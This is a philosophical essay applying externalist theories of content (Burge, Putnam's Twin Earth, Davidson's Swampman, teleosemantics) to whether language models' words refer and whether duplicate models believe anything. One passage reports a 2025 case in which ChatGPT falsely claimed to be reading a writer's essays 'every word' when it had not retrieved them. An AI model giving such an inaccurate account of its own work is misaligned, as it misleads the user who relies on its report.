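Both sides accept that Marr's theory mentions the environment. Marr assumed that the world has certain regularities, which he called natural constraints, and used them to explain how a rigid, automatic process can extract so much from an image. The two sides disagree about whether these regularities help determine which states the system is in or only help explain why its states are so useful. Egan could give duplicates in two different worlds the same computational theory and then explain separately how each benefits from the computation. Burge would say that the duplicates perceive different things, so a theory of what they perceive must distinguish them.

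Burge's reading seems better for explaining illusions, because an illusion is a mistake about the world and the function alone doesn't determine what would count as a mistake. Egan's seems better for explaining how the signal gets processed. Since theories of vision are meant to explain both, the success of Marr's theory doesn't decide between the two readings. The success of Putnam's argument about words doesn't decide between them either. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* calls externalism the received view in semantics but treats psychology as a separate question.

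### From a case to a principle

Burge gave a more general argument in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this argument has replaced the case of the shadows and cracks as the main support for his view of perception. He claims that states which represent the environment "constitutively depend partly on entering into environment-individual causal relations", and that we can know this a priori, that is, without justifying it by observation.

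A state depends constitutively on something if it would not be the same state without that thing. A woman may believe that dolphins are mammals because a teacher told her so. The teacher is only a cause of her belief, since she could have learned it from a book. But Burge would say that she could not have had that belief without some connection to dolphins, even if only through other people.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on *Origins of Objectivity* describes the problem behind the principle. A small tile nearby and a large one further away can produce the same image on the retina. More generally, the same firing of the retina's sensors can have many possible causes, so the firing alone doesn't determine what the animal sees. Burge thinks that the animal's interactions with its surroundings narrow down the possibilities. A visual state is more likely to represent things that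 matter to eating, navigating, mating or escaping than an odd collection of things invented by a philosopher. The animal must also be able to distinguish what it represents from other things.

The principle does not imply that anything perceives. Burge thinks we can know a priori that perceptual states are partly what they are because of relations to an environment, but he regards the existence of such states as an empirical fact. Similarly, we can know that every widow has been married without knowing whether any widows live in Leeds. The comparison is imperfect, because "widow" has a simple definition and Burge does not think that every a priori truth follows from definitions.

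Burge also says that perception "cannot be understood from the armchair", because much of the process is unconscious and too fast for anyone to notice by looking inward. This still leaves room for a general principle, although the example of the retina makes me wonder how much of his argument is a priori. Burge could answer that he doesn't need the details of the eye, only the fact that the same stimulation could have had different causes, which we can know without experiments.

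### Applying the principle to a machine

Write R for the kind of causal relation to an environment that Burge's principle requires. The principle then says:

**for every possible x, if x perceives its surroundings, then x stands in relation R to an environment**

Suppose engineers build a warehouse robot with a camera. A philosopher who accepts the principle can know that it applies to the robot without having seen one. But someone has to investigate to find out whether the robot stands in relation R to anything, because that depends on how the engineers built and trained it and what it has dealt with since. If the robot does not stand in R to an environment, it does not perceive. If it does, it may still not perceive, because Burge says that anti-individualism supplies only some of the conditions on perception.

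Burge does propose a further test, which is whether a system has perceptual constancies. A perceptual constancy is an ability to represent a thing or a property as the same even when the stimulation varies greatly. A person sees a plate as round from an angle, when its image on the retina is an oval, and sees a white shirt as white in the shade. Burge thinks that constancies are sufficient for perception, and conjectures that they are also necessary. A thermostat has no such ability. Its response to its own sensor explains everything it does, so saying that it represents the room's temperature, accurately or inaccurately, adds nothing to the explanation.

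The engineers could tilt the plate and change the lighting to see whether the robot still treats the plate as round and the shirt as white. They would also have to look at how it does so, since a store of memorised pictures might give the right answers over a limited range. Even if the robot's calculations followed some law of optics, the robot might not represent that law. Burge says the visual system doesn't represent the principles it works by, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws.

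Good performance would not settle the matter either, because Burge distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. If false alarms about predators make an animal stronger and more agile, it may live longer than an animal whose alarms are always right. So the robot might do its job well because of states that are often false, or that cannot be true or false at all.

Perception is also only one source of beliefs. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that relations to other speakers help determine some of our concepts, and that in logic and mathematics the most important relation is successful representation of the subject matter. So a machine that had no camera and failed the condition on perception might still have beliefs about prime numbers.

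### What Burge wrote about computers

Burge wrote about computers in a different context in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), part of his work on what entitles us to believe what others tell us. Suppose a mathematician accepts a theorem because a computer has checked more cases than she could in a lifetime. One might think her knowledge rests on observation, much as if she had read it off a gauge.

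Burge had already argued that we can have a priori warrant for believing what someone tells us. The hearer needs her ears to receive the message, but it doesn't follow that her hearing justifies the belief. He later extended this work to proofs that rely on computers. The work draws on a distinction between justification and entitlement, which prepares for most of his arguments in this area, according to the review of *Cognition through Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A person has a *justification* when she can cite good reasons for a belief, and an *entitlement* when she is right to hold it even though she may be unable to cite any.

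If the mathematician is entitled to accept the result, that is a fact about her belief. It does not show that the computer believes the theorem, or settle whether today's AI systems have beliefs. A chatbot's answer might likewise give someone good grounds for a belief whether or not the chatbot has beliefs.

### Do people agree about Twin Earth?

If a case shows what our concepts allow, people who share those concepts should mostly agree about it. Burge took it for granted that XYZ isn't water, because he thought this view was "pretty widely shared" and more secure than any argument for it. Dierig's argument about translation also assumes that the English word "water" is not true of XYZ.

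Psychologists can check how widely people share the verdict. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe, 2020) describes four experiments about a liquid with all the superficial properties of water but a different underlying make-up. People tended to say that it is water in one sense but not in another. *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2021) describes three experiments in which both appearance and underlying make-up affected how people classified samples. Their judgements also came in degrees, depending on how closely a new sample resembled familiar ones.

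Burge could accept that "water" has two senses. In the sense that depends on make-up, Adam has beliefs about water and his counterpart does not, which is enough for the argument. But Burge would then have to show that Adam, who knows no chemistry, is using the word in that sense. If XYZ counts as water to some degree, it may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong to say that the counterpart believes there is water nearby. These results make the water case less secure than Burge assumed. They weaken the arthritis case much less, where the dictionary definition determines what the word applies to, and they do not weaken the argument from Marr.

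Burge could also say that people misapply their own concepts, as the patient in his arthritis example does, so a survey of their answers doesn't show what the concepts allow. But the same reasoning casts doubt on philosophers' judgments. If someone can have the concept of arthritis and be wrong about where arthritis occurs, a philosopher can have the concept of belief and be wrong about which imagined creatures have beliefs.

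*Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds* claims that the argument over surveys misses a more serious problem, which would remain even if philosophers' judgements were expert. Expert agreement can have causes other than a correct grasp of the concept. For example, readers of Putnam's story, unlike the twins, know what is in the rivers. If readers find it hard to set this knowledge aside, they may attribute a difference to the twins' thoughts that exists only in the readers' own thoughts.

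### Concepts made for people and animals

Another objection is that a concept may not settle how to classify things unlike those people developed it for. Until doctors could transfer embryos, the woman who gave birth to a child was always the woman whose egg it came from, so speakers had no need to decide which fact made her the mother. Once one woman could supply the egg and another give birth, the established use of "mother" no longer settled who the mother was.

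The same problem may arise when we apply the word "belief" to machines. People developed the word to describe each other and animals, all of which perceive, want things and act on what they perceive. A system that can converse but does none of these other things might be a borderline case of a believer. Imagining the system more vividly would not help if the concept of belief does not determine an answer.

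Burge's later work suggests a reply. He thinks the difference between perception and mere sensing is a real division in nature that scientists discovered, and that it doesn't depend on how anyone talks. Speakers in 1750 could not have said whether a flask held H2O or XYZ, but on Putnam's view there was already a right answer. Likewise, there might be a right answer about whether a robot perceives, even if we can't find it in the way we talk.

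This reply works only if perception in animals and what goes on in the robot could belong to the same natural kind. Burge explains what animals perceive partly through eating, mating and escaping danger, and a robot does none of these. Perhaps finding its way round a warehouse is close enough to these activities. We can't settle this by reflecting on animals alone. Someone would have to work out which features of animal perception matter to this explanation and whether the robot has them too.

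### Changing the concept

Burge thinks people can change their minds about a thing without changing the concept they use to think about it. This partly answers the objection that, even if our present concept of belief excludes a machine, we could change the concept. Matthen recalls that some philosophers of science once denied Burge's point. They reasoned that because Einstein's theory defines mass differently from Newton's, the two theories are not about the same quantity and don't formally contradict each other. But if people can think with a concept they only partly understand, as Burge argued, physicists can be wrong about mass and later correct themselves. In the same way, people might discover that belief requires less than they had supposed, and that a machine had met the requirement all along.

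If people simply decided to use "believes" for anything that answers questions sensibly, many machines would fit the word without having changed. Similarly, doctors in Burge's second community can truthfully say that a man has "arthritis" in his thigh, but if our own doctors adopted that usage, nobody's thigh would change. We might still have good reason to change how we use "believes" if a new concept explained the behaviour of people and machines together better than the old one does. Finding out whether it did would take evidence about people and machines, which an imagined case judged with the old concept could not provide.

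## Same machine, different surroundings

Daniel Dennett's twin case in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) begins with a soft-drink machine that an American company built to take quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state, Q, and a can drops out. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the machine into Q, but in that case the machine has accepted the slug by mistake.

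Dennett next imagined the machine in Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa is so similar to an American quarter that the new owners can use the machine without changing its insides. Q is now correct when a quarter-balboa triggers it and a mistake when an American quarter does.

What counts as a mistake depends on what the owners use the machine for, and the owners are outside it. But hardly anyone supposes that a drinks machine has beliefs about money. So two machines can be alike inside and differ in what their states stand for, at least in a thin sense, though neither believes anything. (Dennett himself thought human beliefs were less different from this than they seem, because he took belief to be partly a matter of interpretation.)

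SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, answered typed English questions about coloured blocks on a table and moved the blocks on command. Bernard Kobes claimed in *Individualism and Artificial Intelligence* (1990) that the states we attribute to SHRDLU depend on its environment. For example, we might say that the program has recorded that a red block is under a pyramid. If an engineer connected the same code to a warehouse crane, so that the program's symbols tracked crates, we would say instead that it had recorded where a crate was, although the code ran exactly as before.

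An individualist could answer as Egan answered Burge about vision. On this view, the code would be the real theory of SHRDLU, and talk of blocks or crates would only help us follow it. SHRDLU is also an awkward example because its table and blocks existed only as a simulation in the same computer. Whether they count as surroundings depends on what we count as part of the program.

### Two language models with the same weights

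A language model has a far larger vocabulary than SHRDLU, and its twin is easy to describe. Suppose that until 1750 people on Earth and Twin Earth wrote exactly the same things, character for character. Much later, engineers on each planet train a model on those old texts and nothing else. (Modern texts wouldn't do, because chemistry books on the two planets would print different formulas.)

Training starts from random weights. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the starting weights and the order in which the program works through the texts. Write D for the training text, s for the seed, T for the training procedure and W for the finished weights:

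**W = T(D, s)**

If engineers on both planets use the same D, s and T, they get the same W. Their computers also have to do the sums in the same order, since rounding can otherwise produce small differences. The liquid in the rivers doesn't appear in the formula. It affected what people wrote, but both liquids led people to write the same things.

Suppose both models output the sentence "Rivers carry water to the sea". The people who wrote the training texts on Earth used "water" for H2O, and their counterparts used it for XYZ. If a model's word refers to whatever the writers' word referred to, the two outputs are about different liquids. The weights alone would then not determine what a model's words refer to.

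Two AI models can be exact duplicates, unlike Putnam's twins, whose bodies contain different liquids. A model is a list of numbers, and any liquid that cools its computers is part of its surroundings. The arthritis case is harder to reproduce, because a model trained on everything a community wrote would also be trained on its dictionaries, and the two communities' dictionaries define "arthritis" differently. To produce identical models, engineers would have to exclude every text that reflects this difference.

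So far the argument is only about words. To conclude that the models' beliefs differ, we would also have to assume that the models have beliefs and that "water" helps to express some of them.

### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024) describes a very similar pair in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, while answering the argument that language models can't think because they can't see, hear or touch anything. The argument depends on the premise that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. Chalmers tries to refute this premise with the idea of a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery.

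The idea has an eleventh-century precursor in Avicenna, who imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, with his vision covered and his limbs apart, and who still affirms that he exists. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with no senses at all, which begins by thinking only about arithmetic. Such a system seems conceivable, and he holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a particular reason to doubt it.

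One such reason would be a strong form of externalism, on which every thought depends partly on the thinker's environment. Chalmers thinks that Putnam and Burge support only the weaker claim that some thoughts do. Their examples give no reason to doubt that a being without senses could think that two plus two is four. He admits that his arguments are quick and that someone might discover a hidden link between thinking and sensing.

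A pure thinker could also think about itself, about causes and laws, and about whether something outside it produces its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp what redness is, and it couldn't have the ordinary concept of water or of Barack Obama, since it has no connection to either. At most, it could form a description, such as "the stuff around here with such-and-such characteristics".

Chalmers then gives the pure thinker the ability to take in and produce text. After receiving enough sentences about Obama, it can think about him, much as people think about politicians they know only from newspapers. It can acquire the concept of water in the same way. If two physically identical thinkers of this sort were on Earth and Twin Earth, they would process and produce the same "water" sentences, but one would refer to H2O and the other to XYZ. Two pure thinkers without language would not differ in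 this way, because neither would have the concept of water.

These twins differ in their thoughts as well as their words, but only because Chalmers has stipulated that they think. He doesn't claim that real language models are beings of this kind, only that their referents could depend on the environment in a similar way "if language models can refer at all". A model that can refer might still have no thoughts.

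### Does a word's history make it refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the strings a model trains on have histories, which connect them to things in the world whether or not the model has access to those histories. They are replying to the argument that the condition fails because a model trains only on strings of symbols, and the shape of a string doesn't determine what it is about.

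The sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could appear as a trail that ants happen to leave in the sand at a picnic, or as a text message from a logic student called Luke. Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants' trail isn't about anyone. The message is also false, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that sentence in a short article. His only substantial belief about Peano is wrong, and it fits Gödel better. Yet the name he uses refers to Peano, because he got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article would have got the name from the same source. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a model belongs to our community of speakers, as Luke does. They think the case that it does is reasonable but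 not decisive.

Luke's case shows that someone can refer to a man while knowing almost nothing about him. It doesn't follow that something with no beliefs at all could do so. Luke has plenty of beliefs about other things, and he presumably believes that "Peano" is somebody's name.

A critic might add that Luke intends to use the name as other people do, whereas a model intends nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require some such intention, though not an explicit one, since small children refer to things without any idea of a speech community. Ants lack even an implicit intention of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have one, and they distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does.

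Their last example is Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!", and most people would probably say that his words refer to things outside. But most people would also take for granted that Izzy wants to get out. His case suggests that a creature with a mind can refer to the outside world despite being isolated from it, which is close to what Chalmers argued. We still have to decide whether a model is enough like Izzy.

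### Why "water" doesn't mean oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history isn't enough by itself to make a model's words refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke, who thought that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that starts when someone first gives it to a person or thing. But Kripke also said that each new speaker must *intend* to use the name for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Merely copying strings from one place to another doesn't create a chain of this kind.

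Ostertag also thinks that a word's history leaves too many candidates for what it refers to. History can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O and not XYZ, because there was H2O in the word's history and no XYZ. But it can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not oxygen, because every sample of H2O that anyone has called "water" contained oxygen, so oxygen is in the word's history too.

Ordinary speakers' deference to chemists might help, since chemists never call a flask of pure oxygen "water". But chemists also use the word for a glass of drinking water, which is far from pure, and what they mean by it in the laboratory varies with the experiment. Speakers would have to defer to only the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that they could do this without the sort of beliefs and abilities that the simple historical account leaves out.

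Human words have the same problem, so people must have something besides history that solves it, and a model may have some of it too. A model writes that water is wet and that people drink it. These sentences fit water much better than oxygen, though one could then ask what makes "wet" refer to anything.

However, the twin argument needs only one claim from a theory of reference, which is that if a model's "water" refers at all, it can refer to different things depending on whether the model's history contains H2O or XYZ. Ostertag accepts that history can explain this difference, but he doubts whether the word refers. He adds that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference turned out not to require deference.

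### Training instead of naming

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, agree that existing theories of reference don't fit machines, but they blame the theories. Philosophers built them by looking at human beings, and so made accidental features of human life look essential. Cappelen and Dever want to keep the externalist idea and remove those features. They think looking for content in a network's calculations is a mistake, like examining a krone coin's atoms to learn why it is worth something.

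Cappelen and Dever's example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that a bank uses to assess a mortgage applicant called Lucie. SmartCredit classes her as high risk. It has never pointed at a risky borrower and doesn't intend to use a term as its programmers do, so Kripke's account doesn't apply to it directly. Cappelen and Dever suggest that training does for the network what a naming ceremony does for people. Programmers give it thousands of past cases labelled "high risk" or "low risk" and adjust its weights according to how well its outputs match the labels. This connects its output to the property of being high risk.

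It is hard to say exactly which property that is. Suppose a programmer mislabels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. The output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of A, B and C". The scoring method can matter too. Suppose the network gives a high-risk borrower a 0.001 probability of being high risk instead of 0.01. The penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score, but by half under log loss. Since no network gets every case right, two methods could connect the output to slightly different properties.

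Cappelen and Dever would settle such questions by choosing the theory of content that gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge. The best choice can depend on the kind of borrowers a bank has and how it uses the result. So it seems that two banks could run identical copies of SmartCredit and get outputs with different meanings, much as the same state of Dennett's drinks machine can mean different things in two countries.

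This makes it fairly easy for an output to have content, perhaps too easy if we are interested in belief. If an output means "high risk" because that reading is the most informative one for the bank, the bank has learned something about Lucie, but we still don't know whether SmartCredit believes anything about her.

### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy argue in *On the referential capacity of language models* that the debate starts in the wrong place, because it is people who refer, not words. Words are more like instructions to the systems in our heads that handle concepts. We take Luke's message to be about Peano because of how our own minds respond to it, and the ants' trail would give our minds the same letters to work with. They also think the historical account suits only names and words for natural kinds, if it suits anything. It is hard to see what thing in the world the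 history of "democracy" would lead back to, or what "here" could refer to in the output of a model that isn't anywhere in particular.

The twin argument needs only one word to work, so the point about "democracy" does not weaken it. The claim that words never refer would seriously weaken it, but would count just as much against what Putnam said about Oscar's word "water".

Baggio and Murphy still want people to be able to call a machine's biography of Peano false when it gets his life wrong. One idea they consider is that the character a model plays in a conversation could count as a member of our linguistic community, even if the model itself could not.

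### Meaning something without intending to

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the claim in their title by arguing that words need intentions behind them to have meaning. They imagine that Sita sees something in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still say that her statement was false. Her intention seems to have determined which of the two words "bat" she used, even though the other would have fit the situation better.

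They argue that a model has no such intention, so nothing settles which kind of bat its sentence is about. They extend the point to every word. The same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and they think speakers' intentions and other attitudes are needed to determine which one is in use.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model can do without intentions of its own by deferring to human speakers. In one of their examples, Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. What she reports depends on what that speaker intended, so intentions can matter even when a speaker defers. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about models, the word "water" means nothing in either twin's output, and comparing the twins doesn't show that anything depends on surroundings.

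Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably have no intention to communicate, but deny that words need one to have meaning. They point to mistakes people make. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. She didn't intend to say "rats", but she did use the word, with its usual meaning, and in a quiz she would lose the point. Or suppose a doctor texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then tests a patient, it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message had no meaning.

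According to Stone and Stojnić, which word a person has used depends on which entry in her mental dictionary produced it and where that entry came from. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for noise, with separate histories. In their view, a model acquires something like a separate entry for each. During training, occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" shape its internal representations differently from those near "din" and "awful". Which word the model has used then depends on which representation was at work when it output "racket".

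A critic might answer that people who make slips of the tongue usually do mean something by their words. The doctor's text has a meaning because generations of English speakers built up conventions through what they intended, and perhaps something without intentions can't use those conventions. Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots need not take part in these conventions as speakers do. They compare them to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. This seems a fair reply about what words mean, but it doesn't help show that chatbots have beliefs, because the chess program's output is a legal move whether or not the program believes anything about the game.

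Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not retrieved the essays. To call the answer false, we have to give it a meaning, but we don't have to suppose that the system believed it.

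On their account, the word "water" would refer to different liquids in the twin models' outputs, because the word has a different history on each planet. But if neither model has beliefs, the two don't differ in what they believe. The pair would then be a counterexample to the view that a model's weights determine what its words mean, but not to individualism about belief.

### One model, two servers

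Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and a company may run the same model on many computers at once. Exact duplicates are therefore ordinary for software, although nobody can copy a person. Because every copy comes from the same training, there is also no need to imagine matching pasts on two planets, as in the Twin Earth thought experiment.

Suppose a bookshop in Leeds and a clinic in Lisbon both use copies of the same model, and each happens to have a server called Juniper. The bookshop's Juniper handles payments, and the clinic's stores X-rays. An engineer at each firm types the same message: "Juniper fails whenever we save a file. What is wrong with it?" The copies run with the same settings and random choices, and both engineers get the answer "Juniper's disk is full". This is true at the clinic, but the bookshop's disk is nearly empty and its server fails because of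 a faulty cable.

The same weights have produced the same sentence twice, and only one of the two is true. So if the sentences are about anything, they are about different servers. The training text can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both copies. The name "Juniper" seems to get its reference from the engineer who typed it. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss what a model might mean by "tall", they set aside outputs that piggyback on a user's prompt, as "Juniper" does here. Their general argument would still apply to the rest of the sentence.

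It is less clear that there are two beliefs here. If the believer is the set of weights, there is only one believer, and it has no lasting record of either server, since the weights don't change during a conversation. If a believer is a running copy together with its conversation, there are two believers, and they are twins. This problem doesn't usually arise with people, because it is obvious where one person stops and another begins. Cappelen and Dever list unclear boundaries as one way programs differ from us, since programs easily split into smaller programs or combine with others.

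Even if there are two believers, their beliefs may differ only in which object they are about, as in Burge's example of Alfred and the swapped apple. The two copies have the same information about "Juniper", so an individualist could say that their beliefs have the same content, applied to different servers. Burge thought that "water" also captures how Adam thinks of the liquid, but that is harder to believe about a name that first appeared one message ago. So the server example clearly shows that surroundings affect what words refer to, but it is weaker evidence than the "water" example that they affect what the copies think.

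### Pictures and tools

The twin models had dealt only with text, but many systems now also take in pictures and sound. Chalmers says that whether this gives them senses depends on what a sense is. Image files carry information from the environment, but pure language models already had inputs of a kind. It is also far from obvious that a model has any experience of what is in a picture.

The twins would still have the same weights if they were also trained on pictures, because XYZ looks just like water and photographs of rivers on the two planets could match pixel for pixel. But pictures would change how the liquid affects the model, since a photograph of a river depends on the river itself and doesn't require a writer to call the liquid "water". This weakens one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for thinking that models can't intend to refer to things, namely that models train on text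 alone. It doesn't address their argument from how models process information.

Systems in 2026 also work with more than the user's message and the weights. Stone and Stojnić describe systems that add instructions from the developer, newly retrieved search documents, and text produced by other programs during a task. They think these additions may make the output more coherent but, if anything, make it harder to credit a system with intentions. The system still chooses its words by a learned measure of what makes a good reply.

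Such additions connect a copy to its present surroundings. Suppose each copy in the server example can run a command that measures free disk space. The copy in Lisbon gets "0 GB" and the one in Leeds gets "900 GB". From then on their inputs differ and they are no longer duplicates. If both commands had returned the same figure, the copies would have remained duplicates, although each would have measured a different machine.

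Tools also partly answer Baggio and Murphy's question about what "here" could refer to in a model's output. If a copy can measure and restart one server, "this server" obviously refers to the one its commands reach. Still, a thermostat is reliably connected to one room, and Burge didn't think that was enough for it to represent the room's temperature.

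## Duplicates without a history: Swampman and trained models

The two Oscars may think about different liquids, but nobody doubts that both of them think. If a physical duplicate of a thinker had no thoughts at all, it would refute even the weaker supervenience claim that a thing's physical make-up settles whether it has any content. Donald Davidson believed he had described such a duplicate in his 1987 essay "Knowing One's Own Mind", later included in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001).

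### Davidson's double

Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. Swampman greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to go on writing his articles.

Davidson still thinks there is a difference. Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember the house. He also can't mean house by the word "house", because he didn't learn it in a context that would give it the right meaning, "or any meaning at all". Davidson therefore doesn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

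This rests on the view that a belief is a state of the body that we identify partly by its causes outside the body. Similarly, a footprint is only a dent in the sand, but a dent of exactly the same shape made by rain is not a footprint. Swampman's brain states match Davidson's, but a bolt of lightning caused them all.

In a footnote, Davidson adds that he isn't denying thought to everything that arises by accident or that people build. Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history. After some weeks in the house, presumably, he would be able to think about it. It is hard to say when this would happen, and his brain might hardly change between a day when "house" meant nothing and a day when it meant house. But many changes that depend on history can't be dated exactly, such as when a newcomer to a village becomes a local.

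### A machine that gives the right answers

In *Turing's test* (1990), Davidson applied similar reasoning to computers. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed that we stop asking whether machines can think and ask instead whether an interrogator, typing questions to a hidden person and a hidden computer, could tell which was which. Davidson simplified the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

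If Davidson discovered that a friend was made of silicon, he would still consider the friend a person and would change his mind about what people can be made of. He objected to Turing's test because the interrogator sees only words. If a machine types perfect English and seems to know a lot about the world, somebody's thinking must lie behind its answers, but it could be the programmer's. She may have understood English herself and given the machine only rules that connect words with other words.

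Davidson lets the interrogator watch the machine respond to things that both can observe. Suppose it has a camera and produces "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. If a person did this, we could fairly assume she had learned to do it from dealing with dogs. A machine might do it only because an engineer installed the response, and in that case Davidson thinks it doesn't mean dog by "dog".

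He supports this with the example of a man who has never met a dog but knows cogs, creatures that look exactly like dogs. When the man sees a dog, he says "That's a dog", and he is wrong, because his word applies to cogs. The man is disposed to say the same things as we are, so the difference must lie in his past.

Like Twin Earth, this example supports the claim that history helps determine *which* things a word applies to. It doesn't show that a machine without the right history means nothing at all, because the man with the cogs has plenty of thoughts. Davidson needs his wider theory for that conclusion. It says that words and thoughts first get content when two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, which he called triangulation. For example, a child says "dog", and her father, who can see the same animal, agrees or corrects her. If triangulation is the only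 source of content, a machine that has never taken part in it has none, but the cogs example gives us no reason to think it is the only source.

### How much does Swampman lose?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that missing causal links can prevent a thing from having particular thoughts. He imagines Robo-John, who behaves exactly like a man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. Robo-John has no connection with Plato, so he can't mean Plato by "Plato". But Kuczynski denies that this would stop him thinking. A leg, for example, is something that does a certain job for a creature, so anyone who knows the job has the concept, even without having come across a leg. Mathematical thought doesn't seem to require contact with anything either.

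A follower of Davidson could ask how Robo-John got the concept of a creature, or of a job. If every concept did need causal contact, Kuczynski would still call Robo-John intelligent. He would conclude that intelligence isn't a matter of grasping propositions, since a copy of Einstein's brain in a vat would obviously not be stupid. That might show that Robo-John is intelligent, but not that he has beliefs, because beliefs are attitudes to propositions and a being that grasped no propositions would believe nothing.

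Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, examines Davidson's Swampman argument. Swampman remembers nothing from before the lightning, but remembering your house is different from meaning house by "house". Otherwise, a man who had forgotten where he lived couldn't ask the way home. Ludwig then asks what it takes to learn a word. If it takes conscious recognition of the word's meaning, people have learned very few of their own words. If any causal process that leaves a speaker with the right habits is enough, Swampman has learned his words as much as anyone has. Davidson presumably wants something in between, a process in which houses themselves played a part. This requirement is coherent, but the Swampman story contains no argument for it.

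Ludwig finds our intuitions "remarkably silent" on whether Swampman has thoughts, so he asks whether such a duplicate *could* think. If you had come into existence by chance a moment ago, in the middle of this paragraph, with all your apparent memories, you would be wrong about having parents and friends. Yet you can work out in some detail which thoughts you would still have, and the supposition doesn't seem contradictory. Ludwig concludes that a thinking duplicate is possible, unless someone can derive a contradiction from principles at least as obvious.

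Perhaps you have only imagined yourself in the duplicate's place, with your own thoughts. Burge raised a similar worry about people who think they can imagine two functionally identical perceivers seeing different colours. Ludwig answers that we would notice an obvious incoherence. A defender of Davidson can reply that the incoherence isn't obvious. Nobody in 1750, for example, would have noticed anything wrong with the idea of water without hydrogen.

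An externalist can reject Davidson's verdict. Ludwig points out that content might depend on the present community or present surroundings, in which case Swampman could start thinking right away. Ludwig concludes that whether a physical duplicate thinks is an empirical question, which philosophy can't answer.

It is hard to see what evidence would answer this question, though. Every observation of Swampman would match an observation of Davidson. We could look for laws connecting brains with thoughts, but we would have to establish them by studying creatures we already agree can think, and all of those have histories. The same evidence would support both the law that a brain like this produces thoughts and the law that a brain like this produces thoughts if it has the right past.

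### The case against teleosemantics

Davidson used Swampman to support a theory on which thought needs a history, but other philosophers use Swampman to argue against teleosemantics, a family of theories that also require a history. On these theories, a state's content comes from a function that it acquired through selection or learning. For example, a state in a frog's brain might represent flies because evolution selected it for dealing with them.

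*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits Ruth Millikan with developing the theory and David Papineau and Karen Neander with elaborating it. The paper also describes a requirement that the rest of the system use the state in the right way. A tree's rings vary with the weather, but the tree doesn't use them, so they don't represent the weather to the tree.

Suppose a teleosemanticist makes this claim:

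**for every possible x, if x has states with content, then x has the right history of selection**

Swampman has no history of selection. Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, sets out the usual objection to the claim that thought requires one. Swampman would look around, make plans and wonder how he got from a seminar room to a swamp. He would consider the job market when deciding whether to try for a career in philosophy. If he is thinking, the claim is false.

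So Davidson and the critics of teleosemantics draw opposite conclusions from the same story. Ludwig's remark that we lack clear intuitions about the case is awkward for both, because Davidson needs it to be clear that Swampman doesn't think, and the critics need it to be clear that he does.

### Does an oddity test a scientific kind?

According to Richmond, Millikan replies that Swampman is the wrong sort of thing to test the theory on. She regards representation as a real kind, a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that what scientists learn about some members is a good guide to the rest. A vet can learn about horses in general from the few she has treated, because horses inherit their lungs and legs from common ancestors. Swampman is like us only because a philosopher stipulated that he is. He isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*, and by the same reasoning his brain states don't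 belong to the kind *representation*. Any inclination we have to say that he is thinking is no more decisive than a visitor's inclination to call XYZ "water".

In 1996 the journal *Mind & Language* published an exchange about Swampman that included Ludwig's paper. In Richmond's account, Neander sided with Millikan. Daniel Dennett was among those who thought the case too ridiculous to take seriously. Louise Antony observed that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas.

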